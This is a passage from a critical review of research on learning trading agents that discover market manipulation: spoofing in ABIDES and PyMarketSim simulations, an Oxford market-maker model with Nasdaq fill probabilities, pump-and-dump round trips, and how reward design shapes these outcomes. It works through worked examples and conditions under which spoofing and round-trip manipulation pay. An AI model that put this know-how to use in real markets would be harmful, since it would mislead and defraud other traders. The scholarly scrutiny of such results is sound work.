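No research group outside Byrd's college appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest thing to a replication is Warlick (2024), *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a short student report on a summer project that Byrd supervised. Warlick replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The network can take in a continuous stream of prices, so the designer does not have to reduce the market to true-or-false conditions first. This removes one of the helpful features of the original setup.

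The new agent also traded in ABIDES. When it could place and cancel limit orders, it learned to spoof. In the run that Warlick plots, it learned this over 45 days of training and then stayed profitable for five days of testing. But he adds that the agent often learned to trade profitably without spoofing. He guesses that it could detect and profit from hidden regularities in the market, such as the market maker's habits.

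The second finding is more interesting, but the report doesn't include a table of profits or a count of how often each outcome occurred. If honest trading was as profitable as spoofing in those runs, then what an agent learns depends on which other profitable strategies the market offers. Alternatively, the network may have converged on the first decent strategy it found and never discovered a more profitable spoof. Comparing profits between the two kinds of run would help distinguish these explanations.

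Byrd also mentions in his 2025 paper that deep reinforcement-learning agents have spontaneously learned to spoof in the newer simulator, but he gives no data for this. In the experiments he does report, the agent chooses only how much to buy or sell, so they don't test the claim.

Gu and colleagues ran the most thorough similar experiment, but they studied a narrower question because their spoofer learns only its selling price. It trades in PyMarketSim, a separate simulator, against 12 zero-intelligence traders, 12 book-readers and a market maker. They trained it over 2,500 simulated sessions with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that adjusts a neural-network policy in small steps, and averaged its results over 40,000 sessions in each of nine markets.

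Their book-readers work differently from Byrd's. Each one uses recent orders and trades to estimate how likely a bid at each price is to succeed, then picks the price with the best expected gain. It counts a bid that is still waiting as a partial failure. A spoof bid for 200 units just below the best bid therefore counts as many failures, which pushes the estimated chance of success at lower prices towards zero, so the book-reader bids higher.

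The learned spoofer made money in all nine markets. It also earned much more than a spoofer that always offered to sell at one tick above the security's estimated value, especially where the market maker's orders were sparse. So a learning agent can also get better at exploiting misled traders in a second simulator, where the traders who read the order book are designed differently.

Learning agents have also manipulated things other than the order book. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied a price benchmark, and *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) had an agent control the tone of social media posts. Both support the idea that a profit-seeking agent may discover manipulation, but neither replicates the spoofing result.

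Reviews sometimes overstate how broad the evidence is. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from four lines of research that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". Of the studies it cites, only Byrd's 2022 experiment had an agent with ordinary trading actions learn to spoof from a profit reward. It also cites Wang and Wellman's work on evading detectors, which adapted a known spoofing tactic, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). A fairer summary would be that spoofing can arise in one family of simulators, and Warlick's honest runs are a reason to doubt "often".

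## When is spoofing the best policy for a market-making algorithm?

In Byrd's experiments, spoofing was profitable because it repeatedly fooled ten programmed traders. Instead of programmed traders, Cartea and colleagues used a small mathematical model of a market maker's choices. They estimated the model's probabilities from Nasdaq records and calculated which policy earns the most.

Their paper dates from November 2023. García Arenas's 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, kept the paper's model but narrowed the definition of spoofing and added conditions to the main theorem.

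### The model

The market maker acts at fixed intervals, for example every five seconds. Her state consists of the tilt of the book (sell-heavy, neutral or buy-heavy) and her inventory $q$, the number of units she holds, which is negative if she owes shares. If she can hold or owe at most five units, as in the thesis's plots, there are 33 states.

She has seven actions, except at the inventory limits, where she cannot add to her position:

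- bid for one unit at the best bid, or offer one unit at the best ask
- place a large bid or a large offer at the same prices
- buy or sell one unit by market order
- do nothing

Limit orders that don't fill lapse before the next step. Her reward at each step is

$$\text{change in wealth} - \lambda q^2$$

where $q$ is her inventory after the step and λ is her inventory aversion. The model values shares at the mid-price, so a limit order that fills earns her half the spread, and a market order costs her half the spread. The price is equally likely to rise or fall by a tick, so holding shares brings no profit or loss on average. Only the penalty pushes her back towards zero, and it grows quickly: four units cost sixteen times as much as one.

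At most one unit of a large bid can trade, so it differs from a one-unit bid only in its effect on the book. The 2023 version assumes that the book is always buy-heavy at the next step after a large bid, whereas after a one-unit order the tilt changes at its usual rates.

Suppose a market maker who already holds shares places a large bid, then offers shares in the buy-heavy book that results. Neither order is unusual by itself, but she has bid for more of the shares she wants to sell, and the bid's extra size can make her money only through the offer that follows.

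### Two steps in a Cisco book

The Cisco figures for five-second steps show when this pays. These are the chances that an order fills within one step:

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer at the best ask | 6.74% | 10.05% | 17.68% |
| Bid at the best bid | 18.51% | 10.34% | 7.13% |

Suppose a market maker holds one unit, the spread is one cent, and the book is sell-heavy and will stay that way unless she changes the balance. She looks two steps ahead without discounting and stops trading if she sells her last unit.

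If she offers her unit honestly at both steps, she sells it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0674)², or 13.0%. If she starts with a large bid, her offer at the second step fills with probability 17.7%. But there is an 18.5% chance that somebody sells to her through the large bid first, which leaves her with two units.

After the first step of the spoofing plan, her expected penalty is 0.1851 × 4λ + 0.8149 × λ, or 1.56λ. The second step adds 1.31λ. The same arithmetic for the other plans gives:

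| Plan | Expected trading gain (cents) | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer one unit, and again if it doesn't sell | 0.065 | 1.80λ |
| Bid for one unit, then offer one | 0.126 | 3.02λ |
| Place a large bid, then offer one unit | 0.181 | 2.87λ |
| Sell at once by market order | −0.500 | 0 |

The large bid earns 0.116 cents more than honest selling but adds 1.07λ in penalties, so it is the better plan if λ is below about 0.109 cents. Between that and about 0.31 cents, she offers honestly. Above about 0.31 cents, she prefers to pay half the spread to get rid of the share.

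The large bid and the one-unit bid carry the same risk of an unwanted purchase, so comparing them isolates the effect of the tilt. The large bid has a higher gain and a lower penalty entirely because the later offer fills more often, 17.7% of the time instead of 6.7%.

Freezing the book makes the honest plan look slightly worse than it is. In the data, a sell-heavy Cisco book was still sell-heavy five seconds later only 52% of the time. Allowing for this raises the chance of an honest sale to 15.1% but lowers the cutoff only to about 0.097 cents. Her starting position affects the cutoff far more. If she starts with five units in the frozen book, an accidental purchase adds 11λ to that step's penalty instead of 3λ, and the cutoff drops to about 0.027 cents.

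### When she wants the misleading order to fill

The large bid has an advantage of 0.116 cents over honest selling. Four-fifths of that, 0.093 cents, comes from the purchase that a spoofer is supposed to avoid. That purchase is the first half of the quick round trip described earlier, and it earns half the spread.

In the example, a fill on the large bid earns her 0.5 cents and adds 5.65λ to her expected penalty over the two steps. She therefore welcomes it when λ is below about 0.089 cents. Between 0.089 and 0.109 cents, she still places the large bid but hopes that nobody trades with it. With no limit on the number of steps, she prefers a fill if

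$$\frac{\text{spread}}{2} > \lambda(2q+1) + \gamma\,\bigl[V(q) - V(q+1)\bigr]$$

where γ is the discount factor and $V(q)$ is the most she can expect to earn from then on with $q$ units in a buy-heavy book. The left side is her immediate profit. The right side is the extra penalty now, plus the cost of going on with one more unit.

The 2023 paper treated both cases as spoofing. A 2024 set of slides by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, changed the terms, and the thesis uses the new ones. "Quote-based manipulation" now covers any case where the market maker places a large order on the opposite side from the trade she needs, then trades on the resulting tilt in the order book. "Spoofing" is the subset where she would prefer the large order not to fill.

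The 2023 paper plotted whether a market maker holding two units in a sell-heavy book, acting at five-second steps, would want her order filled. With Cisco's figures, she welcomed a fill at low levels of inventory aversion and preferred to avoid one at higher levels. With Amazon's figures, manipulation was optimal only when she welcomed the fill. Under the newer definition, the Amazon market maker therefore never spoofs in that state, although she may send exactly the same orders as the Cisco market maker.

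### The theorem

Theorem 1 removes the two-step limit and lets the book change by itself. It starts from an ordering of the fill probabilities. Write $p^a$ for an offer at the best ask and $p^b$ for a bid at the best bid, with SH, N and BH for sell-heavy, neutral and buy-heavy books. Offers must fill more easily as the book moves from sell-heavy to buy-heavy, and bids less easily:

$$p^a_{SH} < p^a_N < p^a_{BH} \quad\text{and}\quad p^b_{SH} > p^b_N > p^b_{BH}$$

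Then come the two inequalities:

$$p^b_{BH} < p^a_{BH} \quad\text{and}\quad p^a_{SH} < p^b_{SH}$$

For spoofing to be the best policy, an offer must be more likely to fill than a bid when the book is buy-heavy, and a bid must be more likely to fill than an offer when it is sell-heavy. Cisco's stock easily meets both conditions at five seconds. The fill probabilities are 0.1768 for an offer and 0.0713 for a bid in a buy-heavy book, and 0.1851 for a bid and 0.0674 for an offer in a sell-heavy book.

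According to the 2023 paper, this guarantees that manipulation is optimal at some levels of inventory aversion. The guarantee applies when the market maker holds shares in a sell-heavy book or owes shares in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book, the theorem covers only one of the two positions, which for Cisco at five seconds is owing shares.

When λ is close to zero, inventory hardly matters, so she places whichever order fills more easily. In a sell-heavy book, that is a bid. A large bid turns the book buy-heavy, so an offer then fills easily and she sells. If that offer is also large, it turns the book sell-heavy again. She earns half a spread from each fill, and each large order makes her next one easier to fill.

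There is a gap in this argument, which the thesis closes with a further condition. If bids in a sell-heavy book filled far more readily than offers in a buy-heavy one, she might do better to leave the book alone and keep bidding for one unit at a time. This happens in the frozen two-step example. Two one-unit bids bring in 0.185 cents on average, slightly more than the 0.181 from the spoofing plan, so they win if λ is below about 0.005 cents. The thesis therefore requires the two probabilities to be similar. For Cisco, the tightest part of this requirement is

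$$p^b_{SH} - p^a_{BH} < \bigl(p^a_{BH} - \max\{p^a_N, p^b_N\}\bigr) \times \frac{P(SH \to N)}{P(SH \to SH)}$$

The fraction compares how often a sell-heavy book turns neutral by itself with how often it stays sell-heavy. The left side is 0.008 and the right side is 0.0734 × 0.39/0.52, or about 0.055, so Cisco satisfies this inequality as well.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that fails them may still reward manipulation. The theorem shows that manipulation pays at some levels of λ, but not which ones. The proof uses values close to zero.

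The theorem describes the best policy but doesn't show that an algorithm would learn it. Cartea and colleagues assume that the algorithm finds the best policy, and point out that standard methods such as Q-learning are designed to do so. The assumption is reasonable for this model, which has 33 states and needs a Q-learning table of only 213 entries. But they didn't train an agent from scratch in either version of the paper. They computed the policies by policy iteration, which calculates the best policy from known probabilities.

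To discover spoofing by trial and error, an agent would need a market that reacts to its large orders. Recorded orders don't react, so an agent trained by replaying old data would find large bids no more useful than small ones, unless somebody had added a rule that makes the market respond to size. Byrd's experiment is better evidence that an agent can discover spoofing, while the Oxford model better explains why spoofing is worthwhile.

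### Inventory aversion and the spread

For a market maker who holds shares, the best action changes in a fixed order as her aversion to inventory, λ, rises: a one-unit bid, a large bid, a large offer, a one-unit offer, then a market order to sell. In a given state, some of these actions may not be best at any λ. Manipulation starts with the large bid, so it requires a fairly low λ, and the more units she already holds, the lower λ must be.

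García Arenas also proves that the market maker will never manipulate if λ is above a certain bound. For Cisco at five seconds, his formula gives a bound of about 32 cents, over thirty times the spread. But he notes that she would not make markets at all unless λ were several orders of magnitude below the spread, so the bound does not rule out manipulation by any realistic market maker. The cutoffs of around a tenth of a cent in the two-step example are probably a better guide.

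His own calculations mostly use a λ of 0.001 or 0.01 cents, values at which manipulation is frequent. With λ at 0.01 cents, a lone market maker in Cisco that started with no inventory completed an average of 37 manipulative sequences in 50 half-second steps. Neither version estimates λ for a real trading firm, which is the most important number missing from this work, so it remains unclear whether actual market makers are tolerant enough to manipulate.

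A wider spread makes manipulation more attractive. Every trading gain in the model is proportional to the spread, and every penalty is proportional to λ, so only the ratio of the two affects the best policy. If the spread halves and the fill probabilities stay the same, every cutoff for λ halves too. As the spread approaches zero, any given market maker eventually stops manipulating, because she can sell immediately with a market order at almost no cost. In practice, the exchange's tick size keeps the spread from shrinking that far.

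### The Nasdaq test

To estimate the fill probabilities, the researchers added an imaginary one-share order to the back of the queue at each step and checked whether it would have filled before the next step. They ran eighteen tests, one for each of six stocks at steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. The data covered April 2023, excluding the first and last fifteen minutes of each trading day.

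All eighteen cases pass the two inequalities. Assuming a large order always tilts the book, seventeen also pass the similarity condition. Microsoft fails it at half a second because the gap between the fill rates for offers in a buy-heavy book (13.3%) and bids in a sell-heavy one (12.2%) is too large. The ordering of the fill probabilities also has a tiny exception, although the thesis describes it as holding throughout. At one second, bids for Tesla fill 26.60% of the time in a neutral book and 26.61% in a buy-heavy one, though the second figure should be lower. This is probably noise, but García Arenas gives no margins of error to check it against.

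Most liquid shares would probably satisfy the two inequalities, which hold wherever a buy-heavy book tends to precede buying and a sell-heavy book tends to precede selling.

A book that she has tilted may not behave like one that tilted by itself, because part of the faster filling in buy-heavy books comes from short sell queues, which a large bid does not create. Offers in buy-heavy Cisco books filled 17.7% of the time. If that rate were below about 15.0%, Cisco would fail the similarity condition at five seconds. The rate would fall that far if short queues accounted for a little over a third of its rise from the neutral figure of 10.05%.

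### How much depends on the large order

The 2023 theorem assumes that a large order always tilts the book. The thesis allows for failure with probability κ and splits the failures equally between the other two regimes. The result still holds if, from every starting point, the large order makes the intended regime more likely than usual and each of the others less likely.

For most of the shares, κ can be as high as 0.2 to 0.5, so in some of them a large order only has to work half the time. For Cisco and Intel, the limit is only 0.04 to 0.2. At five seconds, a large order in Cisco has to work at least 84% of the time.

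That limit is probably too strict, because the thesis's model assumes that half of all failed large bids leave the book sell-heavy. A buy-heavy Cisco book turns sell-heavy within five seconds only 8% of the time, so even a modest failure rate makes a large bid look worse than no bid in the model. A failed bid would more plausibly leave the book as it was.

The size of the order is a bigger concern. Cisco's best bid and best ask each held about 2,100 shares on average. Suppose the book holds 4,200 shares, with 1,400 on the bid and 2,800 on the ask, which puts it right at the sell-heavy threshold. To make it buy-heavy, the trader must bid for more than 4,200 shares, about eighteen times the average buy limit order in a sell-heavy Cisco book.

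The model lets at most one unit of this order trade. The researchers defend this on the grounds that few sell market orders arrive when a book is buy-heavy. García Arenas also tried letting two units fill, with half the probability of one, and manipulation remained optimal in simulations for Amazon and Cisco. But this test doesn't cover the case a spoofer should fear most, a large seller who takes the whole order. If a unit is 100 shares, the spoofer would go from holding one unit to holding 43, and her penalty would rise 1,849-fold. The price would probably also fall, which the model leaves out.

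The timing is also artificial. The book stays tilted after her large bid expires only because other traders are assumed to react late and add their own orders to the heavy side. Five seconds is a long delay for automated traders, and a real spoofer doesn't depend on that delay because she can leave both orders standing.

Manipulation also persisted when the trading day had only 30 steps, when the price trended slightly upward, and when each order could be placed at one of three price levels. In all of these versions, the other traders keep responding to imbalance in the same way, however often the market maker misleads them. She also faces no punishment, whereas the investor in Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) has to allow for a fine.

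### Two market makers

García Arenas then put two of these market makers in the same book, one with a λ of 0.01 cents and a more tolerant one with a λ of 0.001 cents. Large orders from both on the same side tilt the book toward that side, while large orders on opposite sides offset each other's effect on the tilt. Each market maker can observe the tilt but not the other's inventory, and they don't compete for fills.

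In the offline version, each follows the policy that would be best if she were alone. In the online version, they start from those policies and continue with Q-learning until neither policy has changed for 100,000 steps. These are the average numbers of manipulative sequences in 50 half-second steps when the less tolerant market maker starts with four units and the other owes four:

| | Alone | Together, offline | Together, online |
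| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, less tolerant | 14.5 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| Amazon, more tolerant | 14.5 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| Cisco, less tolerant | 9.6 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Cisco, more tolerant | 7.9 | 19.7 | 14.5 |

In the offline version, both algorithms manipulate more than they would alone, because each can exploit a tilt in the order book that the other has created. They rarely work against each other. For Amazon and Cisco stock, they placed opposing large orders in less than 5% of the cases in which they used large orders. Neither has learned anything about the other, but both respond to the same public signal, so they tend to push the book in the same direction.

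After further learning, the less tolerant market maker almost never starts a sequence of its own. García Arenas interprets this as coordination, in which it leaves the risky large orders to its rival and trades on the tilt they produce, though the two have no agreement and cannot communicate. This is the only part of the work in which an algorithm learns by trial and error, and the learning begins with a policy that already manipulates, so the result shows how manipulation changes when two learners meet but not how it first arises.

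The figures for market makers trading alone need some care because the thesis gives two averages, 14.52 and 17.37, for the same market maker in the same situation, trading Amazon with four units. The numbers for all six shares make sense if the columns actually list one market maker's three starting positions and then the other's.

García Arenas concludes that two offline market makers who both start with four units interfere with each other and manipulate less. With the columns reordered, this interference disappears for the Amazon pair, who complete 16.2 and 18.3 sequences together, compared with 14.5 and 17.4 alone.

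The order book can still be distorted after online learning, even though the number of sequences drops, because the count leaves out a market maker who only trades on the imbalance her rival creates. In the online Amazon runs with opposite starting positions, exactly one of the two market makers sent a large order in about 26 of the 50 steps.

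## Which other forms of manipulation have learning agents found?

Pump-and-dump by trading is the main form of manipulation that learning agents have found, apart from spoofing and the manipulation of benchmarks and social media mentioned earlier. Three studies report a version of it, and in each, something has to hold the price up while the agent sells.

### Trades evolved against trend-followers

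In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) asked whether a program could discover manipulation when its builder had no trading strategy in mind, a case in which it is unclear who would be responsible. He therefore gave his program no strategy to adjust and had it search directly for the most profitable list of trades.

His artificial market has 900 ordinary traders, who take turns to place an order for one share. Each trader predicts the price from its distance to a fixed fundamental value of 10,000, its recent trend, and random noise. The weights on fundamental value and noise vary between 0 and 1, while the weight on the trend can be as high as 100. Trends in this market are usually a few hundredths of a percent and the noise is a few percent, so the large weight makes trend and noise about equally important.

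Once every ten orders, the program chooses whether to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, making 800 choices in a run. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to select these actions. It started with 10,000 random lists of actions and ran each one through the market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists unchanged and replaced most of the others with new lists, each made by combining parts of two kept lists. It then changed some of the new lists' actions at random. After 1,500 rounds, or 15 million simulated markets, Mizuta examined the best list.

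The genetic algorithm scores each list once, on its total profit, so it doesn't need to calculate how much of a late sale's profit is due to an early purchase. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, it has no policy and no estimates for single actions.

A fixed list, however, cannot respond to events. Mizuta also gave the ordinary traders the same random numbers in every run, so the algorithm could use hindsight to pick the best moments to trade. He accepts that nobody could test the list on new data, but argues that this doesn't matter because he was only investigating whether an algorithm can discover manipulation.

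With the best list, the program bought heavily at the start, around the 2,000th order, and the price rose. Around the 3,000th order, it bought much less, but the price kept climbing. The price was now above the fundamental value, which gave the ordinary traders a reason to expect a fall, but the recent rise influenced them more. Between about the 4,000th and 6,000th orders, the program sold its shares for more than it had paid.

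Mizuta then repeated the search with price impact switched off, so that the program's trades did not affect the price. The best list now consisted mostly of buying and holding, and the pump-and-dump pattern disappeared. The price was below the fundamental value and the simulation valued any leftover shares at 10,000, so buying and holding was an easy way to profit without manipulation. This control is the most useful part of the study because both searches had hindsight, but only the one with price impact produced manipulation. It also supports the earlier point that recorded data give an agent no reason to manipulate.

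Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once, as he notes, so it doesn't show how easily a search finds manipulation. He also didn't try a lower weight on the trend or report how much the manipulative list earned compared with buying and holding in the same market.

### Why a round trip can pay without any followers

In Mizuta's market, trend-followers hold the price up. The market that Tsaknaki and colleagues gave their agent has no other traders at all, only a rule for the price. With $v_t$ again standing for the amount bought at step $t$, the price $S_t$ moves according to

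$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma \xi_t$$

and the agent trades at

$$\tilde S_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$$

In the first equation, θ sets the size of the permanent impact, and the last term is random noise with volatility σ. In the second, κ is a temporary cost that raises the price paid for large purchases and lowers the price received for large sales, but does not affect later prices. The exponent δ is below 1, so impact grows less than proportionally with trade size. With their value of 0.1, an order ten times as large moves the price only 26% further.

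A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a share costs $10.00, and a trader buys 100 shares four times and then sells all 400 at once. The temporary cost is half a cent a share for every 100 shares in the order. Compare two impact rules that agree on an order for 400 shares but not on one for 100:

| | Proportional impact | Less than proportional (square root) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price change from an order for 100 shares | 1 cent | 2 cents |
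| Price change from an order for 400 shares | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| Average price she pays | $10.020 | $10.035 |
| Market price before she sells | $10.040 | $10.080 |
| Price she receives, after temporary cost | $10.020 | $10.060 |
| Profit | $0 | $10 |

Under the square-root rule, four purchases of 100 shares raise the price twice as much as one purchase of 400. The trader pays part of this increase on her later purchases but receives all of it when she sells. If she bought 400 shares at once and sold them 100 at a time, she would lose $6. She would also earn $10 if she started by selling, with four sales of 100 borrowed shares, and then bought back all 400 at once.

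With proportional impact (δ = 1), no arrangement of the trades would help her. Because purchases and sales add up to zero, the expected cash from any round trip simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] = -\left(\kappa - \frac{\theta}{2}\right)\sum_{t} v_t^2$$

This is never positive if κ is at least half of θ. In the example, κ is exactly half of θ, so she breaks even. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, κ is three times θ, so every round trip would lose money if impact were proportional to trade size. But when δ is below 1, the gain from impact grows with the trade size to the power 1 + δ, while the temporary cost grows with its square. The gain therefore exceeds the cost only for small enough trades, and profit is highest at a size between zero and the break-even point.

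Huberman and Stanzl proved a general version of this in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004). If permanent impact follows the same rule at all times, it must be proportional to volume to rule out quasi-arbitrage, a series of round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, even relative to its risk. Temporary impact can take other forms. They also point out that several published estimates of price impact are not proportional to volume. Either those markets can be manipulated, or the estimates are flawed because they wrongly treat the impact rule as constant over time or fail to separate temporary from permanent impact.

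Jim Gatheral's *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact* (2010) showed that even if impact fades exponentially, it has to be proportional to volume to prevent profitable round trips. According to *Optimal attacks*, an undated working paper, a market can meet Huberman and Stanzl's condition of proportional impact and still reward round trips if price-based rules force some investors to trade. Mizuta's trend-followers aren't forced to trade, but they create a similar opportunity because the agent's purchases change what other traders buy later.

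### What the agent earned

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their agent with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method that uses one neural network to choose the size of each trade and another to estimate its value. The agent observes its holdings, the current step and the price, but not θ, κ or δ. It trained on 500 simulated rounds of 21 steps each.

They compared it with a more conventional approach, in which a trader knows the correct form of the price equations but has to estimate the three parameters from past orders. A standard optimiser then works out the best round trip from those estimates. They tried this with 500 and with 5,000 past orders. They also calculated two strategies from the true parameters, one of them restricted to a single buying speed and a single selling speed. These are the average gains per round, in ten-thousandths of a price unit, when they tested each strategy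 on 1,000 new rounds:

| Strategy | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning agent | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Model fitted to 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Model fitted to 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| True parameters, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| True parameters, any speeds | 48 | 25 | 23 |

At the highest volatility, no strategy made a statistically significant profit, not even the two that used the true parameters. A profitable strategy may still have existed, because noise does not change the expected gain from a given series of trades. If the agent's expected gain is 0.0005 per round, detecting it at this volatility would take about 30,000 rounds.

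At 0.003, the agent's gain was significant, while the model fitted to 5,000 orders barely broke even. Only 5% of the fitted models had an average result significantly different from zero, which is about what chance would produce. At 0.002, the 5,000-order model earned more than twice as much as the agent, but the agent still beat the model fitted to 500 orders.

The fitted models' large losses probably come from trading too much. At the highest volatility, the standard error of κ with 500 orders was nearly six times κ's true value, so many of the estimates must have been close to zero or negative. An optimiser given a cost near zero will choose enormous trades. A cautious trader would have capped the trade size or discarded implausible estimates, so the agent was competing with a fairly naive version of the conventional approach. The comparison is also uneven because the results for the fitted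 models are averages over 100 separate fits, while Tsaknaki and colleagues report no such average over separately trained agents.

The highest volatility setting was meant to be realistic. It is Microsoft's daily volatility in April 2018, scaled to an order that lasts 0.39 of a day. But the price equation adds noise of that size at each of the 21 steps, which makes the whole round about 4.6 times as volatile as the estimate from the data. The middle setting may therefore be more realistic than it looks, provided the impact parameters are right.

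The choice of δ makes manipulation more profitable. Using their formula and parameters, I calculate an expected gain of about 0.0010 for the best two-speed round trip. Changing only δ, to the more familiar square-root rule (δ = 0.5), reduces that gain by about 95%.

### Did the agent discover the manipulation?

The agent's pattern of 20 purchases and one final sale makes money when the trades are small, as the arithmetic above shows. It is much less clear whether the agent learned the pattern for that reason.

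Tsaknaki and colleagues print a reward equal to the price times the amount bought, minus the temporary cost, which counts purchases as income. Over a round trip, this reward adds up to what the agent paid minus what it received, the opposite of its profit. In the example above, the trader who earned $10 under the square-root rule would score −30, and a trader who did nothing would score zero. An agent that weighted all its rewards equally should therefore have avoided the round trip.

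But the agent discounts later rewards by 1% a step, so the early purchases count almost in full and the final sale counts for less. With this discount, the same round trip scores about +69. It would score about +88 if the trades had no permanent impact on the price. The printed reward therefore favours buying early and selling at the end even in a market where manipulation is impossible.

Reversing the sign of the price term makes the reward equal to the agent's actual cash flow, and it led the agent to sell first. Discounting can explain this result too, because the agent now receives money early and pays to buy back later. Both strategies are profitable because the market treats buying and selling alike. But an agent that had learned only from its profit would have had no reason to prefer either order, and might have bought first in some training runs and sold first in others.

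The test results also raise doubts. The spread of the agent's gains is about 2.6 times the volatility at all three settings, which suggests that the agent held nearly the same number of shares each time. The researchers may have tested one trained agent at all three volatilities. If they instead trained a new agent for each, a more than eightfold increase in noise barely changed what the agents learned. That would be surprising if the agents had to detect their own tiny effect on the price, but not if they were responding mainly to the reward's sign and discount.

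The printed reward formula cannot be the whole explanation either, because it rewards the agent for trading as much as possible. Tsaknaki and colleagues calculate that the immediate reward is highest when the agent buys $S_t/2\kappa$ units. At a price of 1, that is about 1,667 units, far above the limit of 15. Buying 15 units at each step and selling them all at the end would lose about 28 a round, whereas the agent gained 0.0005. The spread of its results suggests that it bought about 0.05 units a step. The code probably differs from the printed formulas somewhere, perhaps in how it scales the trades.

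The economics index RePEc lists no revised version of the July 2026 paper, and the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa lists it as in press without naming a journal. A control like Mizuta's would largely settle whether the agent learned to manipulate the market. If the agent still bought for 20 steps and sold at the last when its trades had no permanent impact, manipulation would not explain the pattern. Without that test, run with the corrected reward and no discounting, the paper is good evidence that profitable round trips exist in such a market but weak evidence that the agent discovered them.

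### Repeated cycles in a herding market

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) also uses an evolutionary search, but it evolves a policy instead of a fixed list. The agent is a small neural network with 530 parameters. Each day it receives seven inputs, including the recent return and its own holdings, and sets how much to buy and how much to sell. The other traders are 20,000 retail investors who tend to buy after the price has risen.

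Over 2,000 trading days, the agent went through 8 to 11 cycles of about 222 days each. In each cycle, it bought aggressively for about 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for 38, sold gradually for 130, then waited for 28. It made money in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7%. The retail investors' random choices differed from run to run, so the agent had clearly not memorised one particular market, whereas Mizuta's list may have been fitted to one.

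Wash trading is buying and selling to oneself to create false activity. Zhou and colleagues wrote a rule that wash trading raises the price without changing the agent's holdings, which comes close to giving the agent a ready-made manipulative action. But the cycles don't depend on that effect. When they removed it without retraining the agent, its average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%.

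The main text describes the reward as the final return on the portfolio, but the supplement mentions a bonus for completing cycles. An agent trained without the bonus still went through 6 to 11 cycles and made a higher profit, so the bonus cannot be the reason for the cycles.

The herd matters very little. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the agent's orders outweigh the herd's by about 140 to 1, and the cycles continue in a simplified set of equations without the herd. The agent therefore seems to profit mostly from the price formula, as in Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, and hardly at all from misleading other investors.

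The title's claim that square-root impact is necessary goes further than the evidence. It is based on the simplified equations, which stop producing steady cycles when impact is proportional to volume. Zhou and colleagues didn't train an agent in a market with proportional impact. They found that agents could still make money with less capital than the equations require for steady cycles, so a lack of steady cycles doesn't rule out profitable manipulation.

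### Layering and quote stuffing

No published study appears to show an agent learning layering or quote stuffing. This is weak evidence that agents can't learn them, because the experiments so far gave agents almost no opportunity to do so.

Layering is impossible in the Oxford model because the market maker never has more than one order waiting. Byrd's spoofing agent could produce layers by placing a new bid after the market had moved and leaving the old one waiting. Byrd doesn't report whether this happened, and his detector couldn't have identified layering because it ignores prices.

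None of these studies fairly tests whether an agent would discover quote stuffing. The markets of Tsaknaki and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues have no order book to flood. Mizuta's has one, but his program could send only one order at each turn and couldn't cancel orders. Byrd's agent could cancel, but it paid for each message and chose one action at a time. A fair test would need an exchange that slows down under heavy traffic and an agent that can send thousands of messages before its rivals respond.

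## Which rewards lead a trading agent to manipulate?

Most of the agents described so far were rewarded for some version of profit. But a designer who rewards profit still has to decide how much later gains count, what price to put on shares the agent hasn't sold, and what to charge for orders, trades and misconduct. Each of these choices can make manipulation more or less worthwhile.

### How much later profits count

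A misleading order earns nothing by itself. It pays only through a later trade. Suppose that trade comes $k$ steps later and the misleading order adds $G$ to its profit, while placing the order costs $C$ now, including any honest trade the agent gives up. The order is worth placing if

$$\gamma^k G > C$$

where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0, the left side is 0 and the agent has no reason to tilt the book. The agent in the two-step example gave up an honest offer in order to bid first, which is why it needed a γ of about 0.59 or more.

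How patient a discount factor γ makes an agent depends on how often the agent acts, because γ is applied once per action. Suppose other traders take one second to react to a large bid. An agent that acts once a second with a γ of 0.9 values the later profit at 90% of its full amount. One that acts ten times a second with the same γ values it at only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and would need a γ of about 0.99 to be equally patient.

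### What price to put on unsold shares

There are two common ways to calculate trading profit. Realised profit counts a gain or loss only when the agent sells. Marked profit also counts every change in the value of the shares it still holds, usually at the mid-price:

$$\text{realised: } r_t = n_t\,(p_t - \bar p) \qquad\qquad \text{marked: } r_t = \Delta\text{cash}_t + \Delta(q_t m_t)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of shares sold at price $p_t$, $\bar p$ is their average purchase price, $q_t$ is the number of shares held and $m_t$ is the mid-price. If the agent starts and ends with no shares, both versions add up to the same total. But the rewards arrive at different times, which changes what an agent learns if it discounts future rewards.

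Suppose the best bid is 10.00, the best ask is 10.02, and the agent holds 1,000 shares. It bids for a single share at 10.01. The mid-price rises from 10.01 to 10.015, so its marked profit rises by $5, although nobody has reacted to the bid. At the next step it cancels, the mid-price falls back, and it loses the $5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss counts as $4.50, so the agent earns a net discounted reward of 50 cents without trading.

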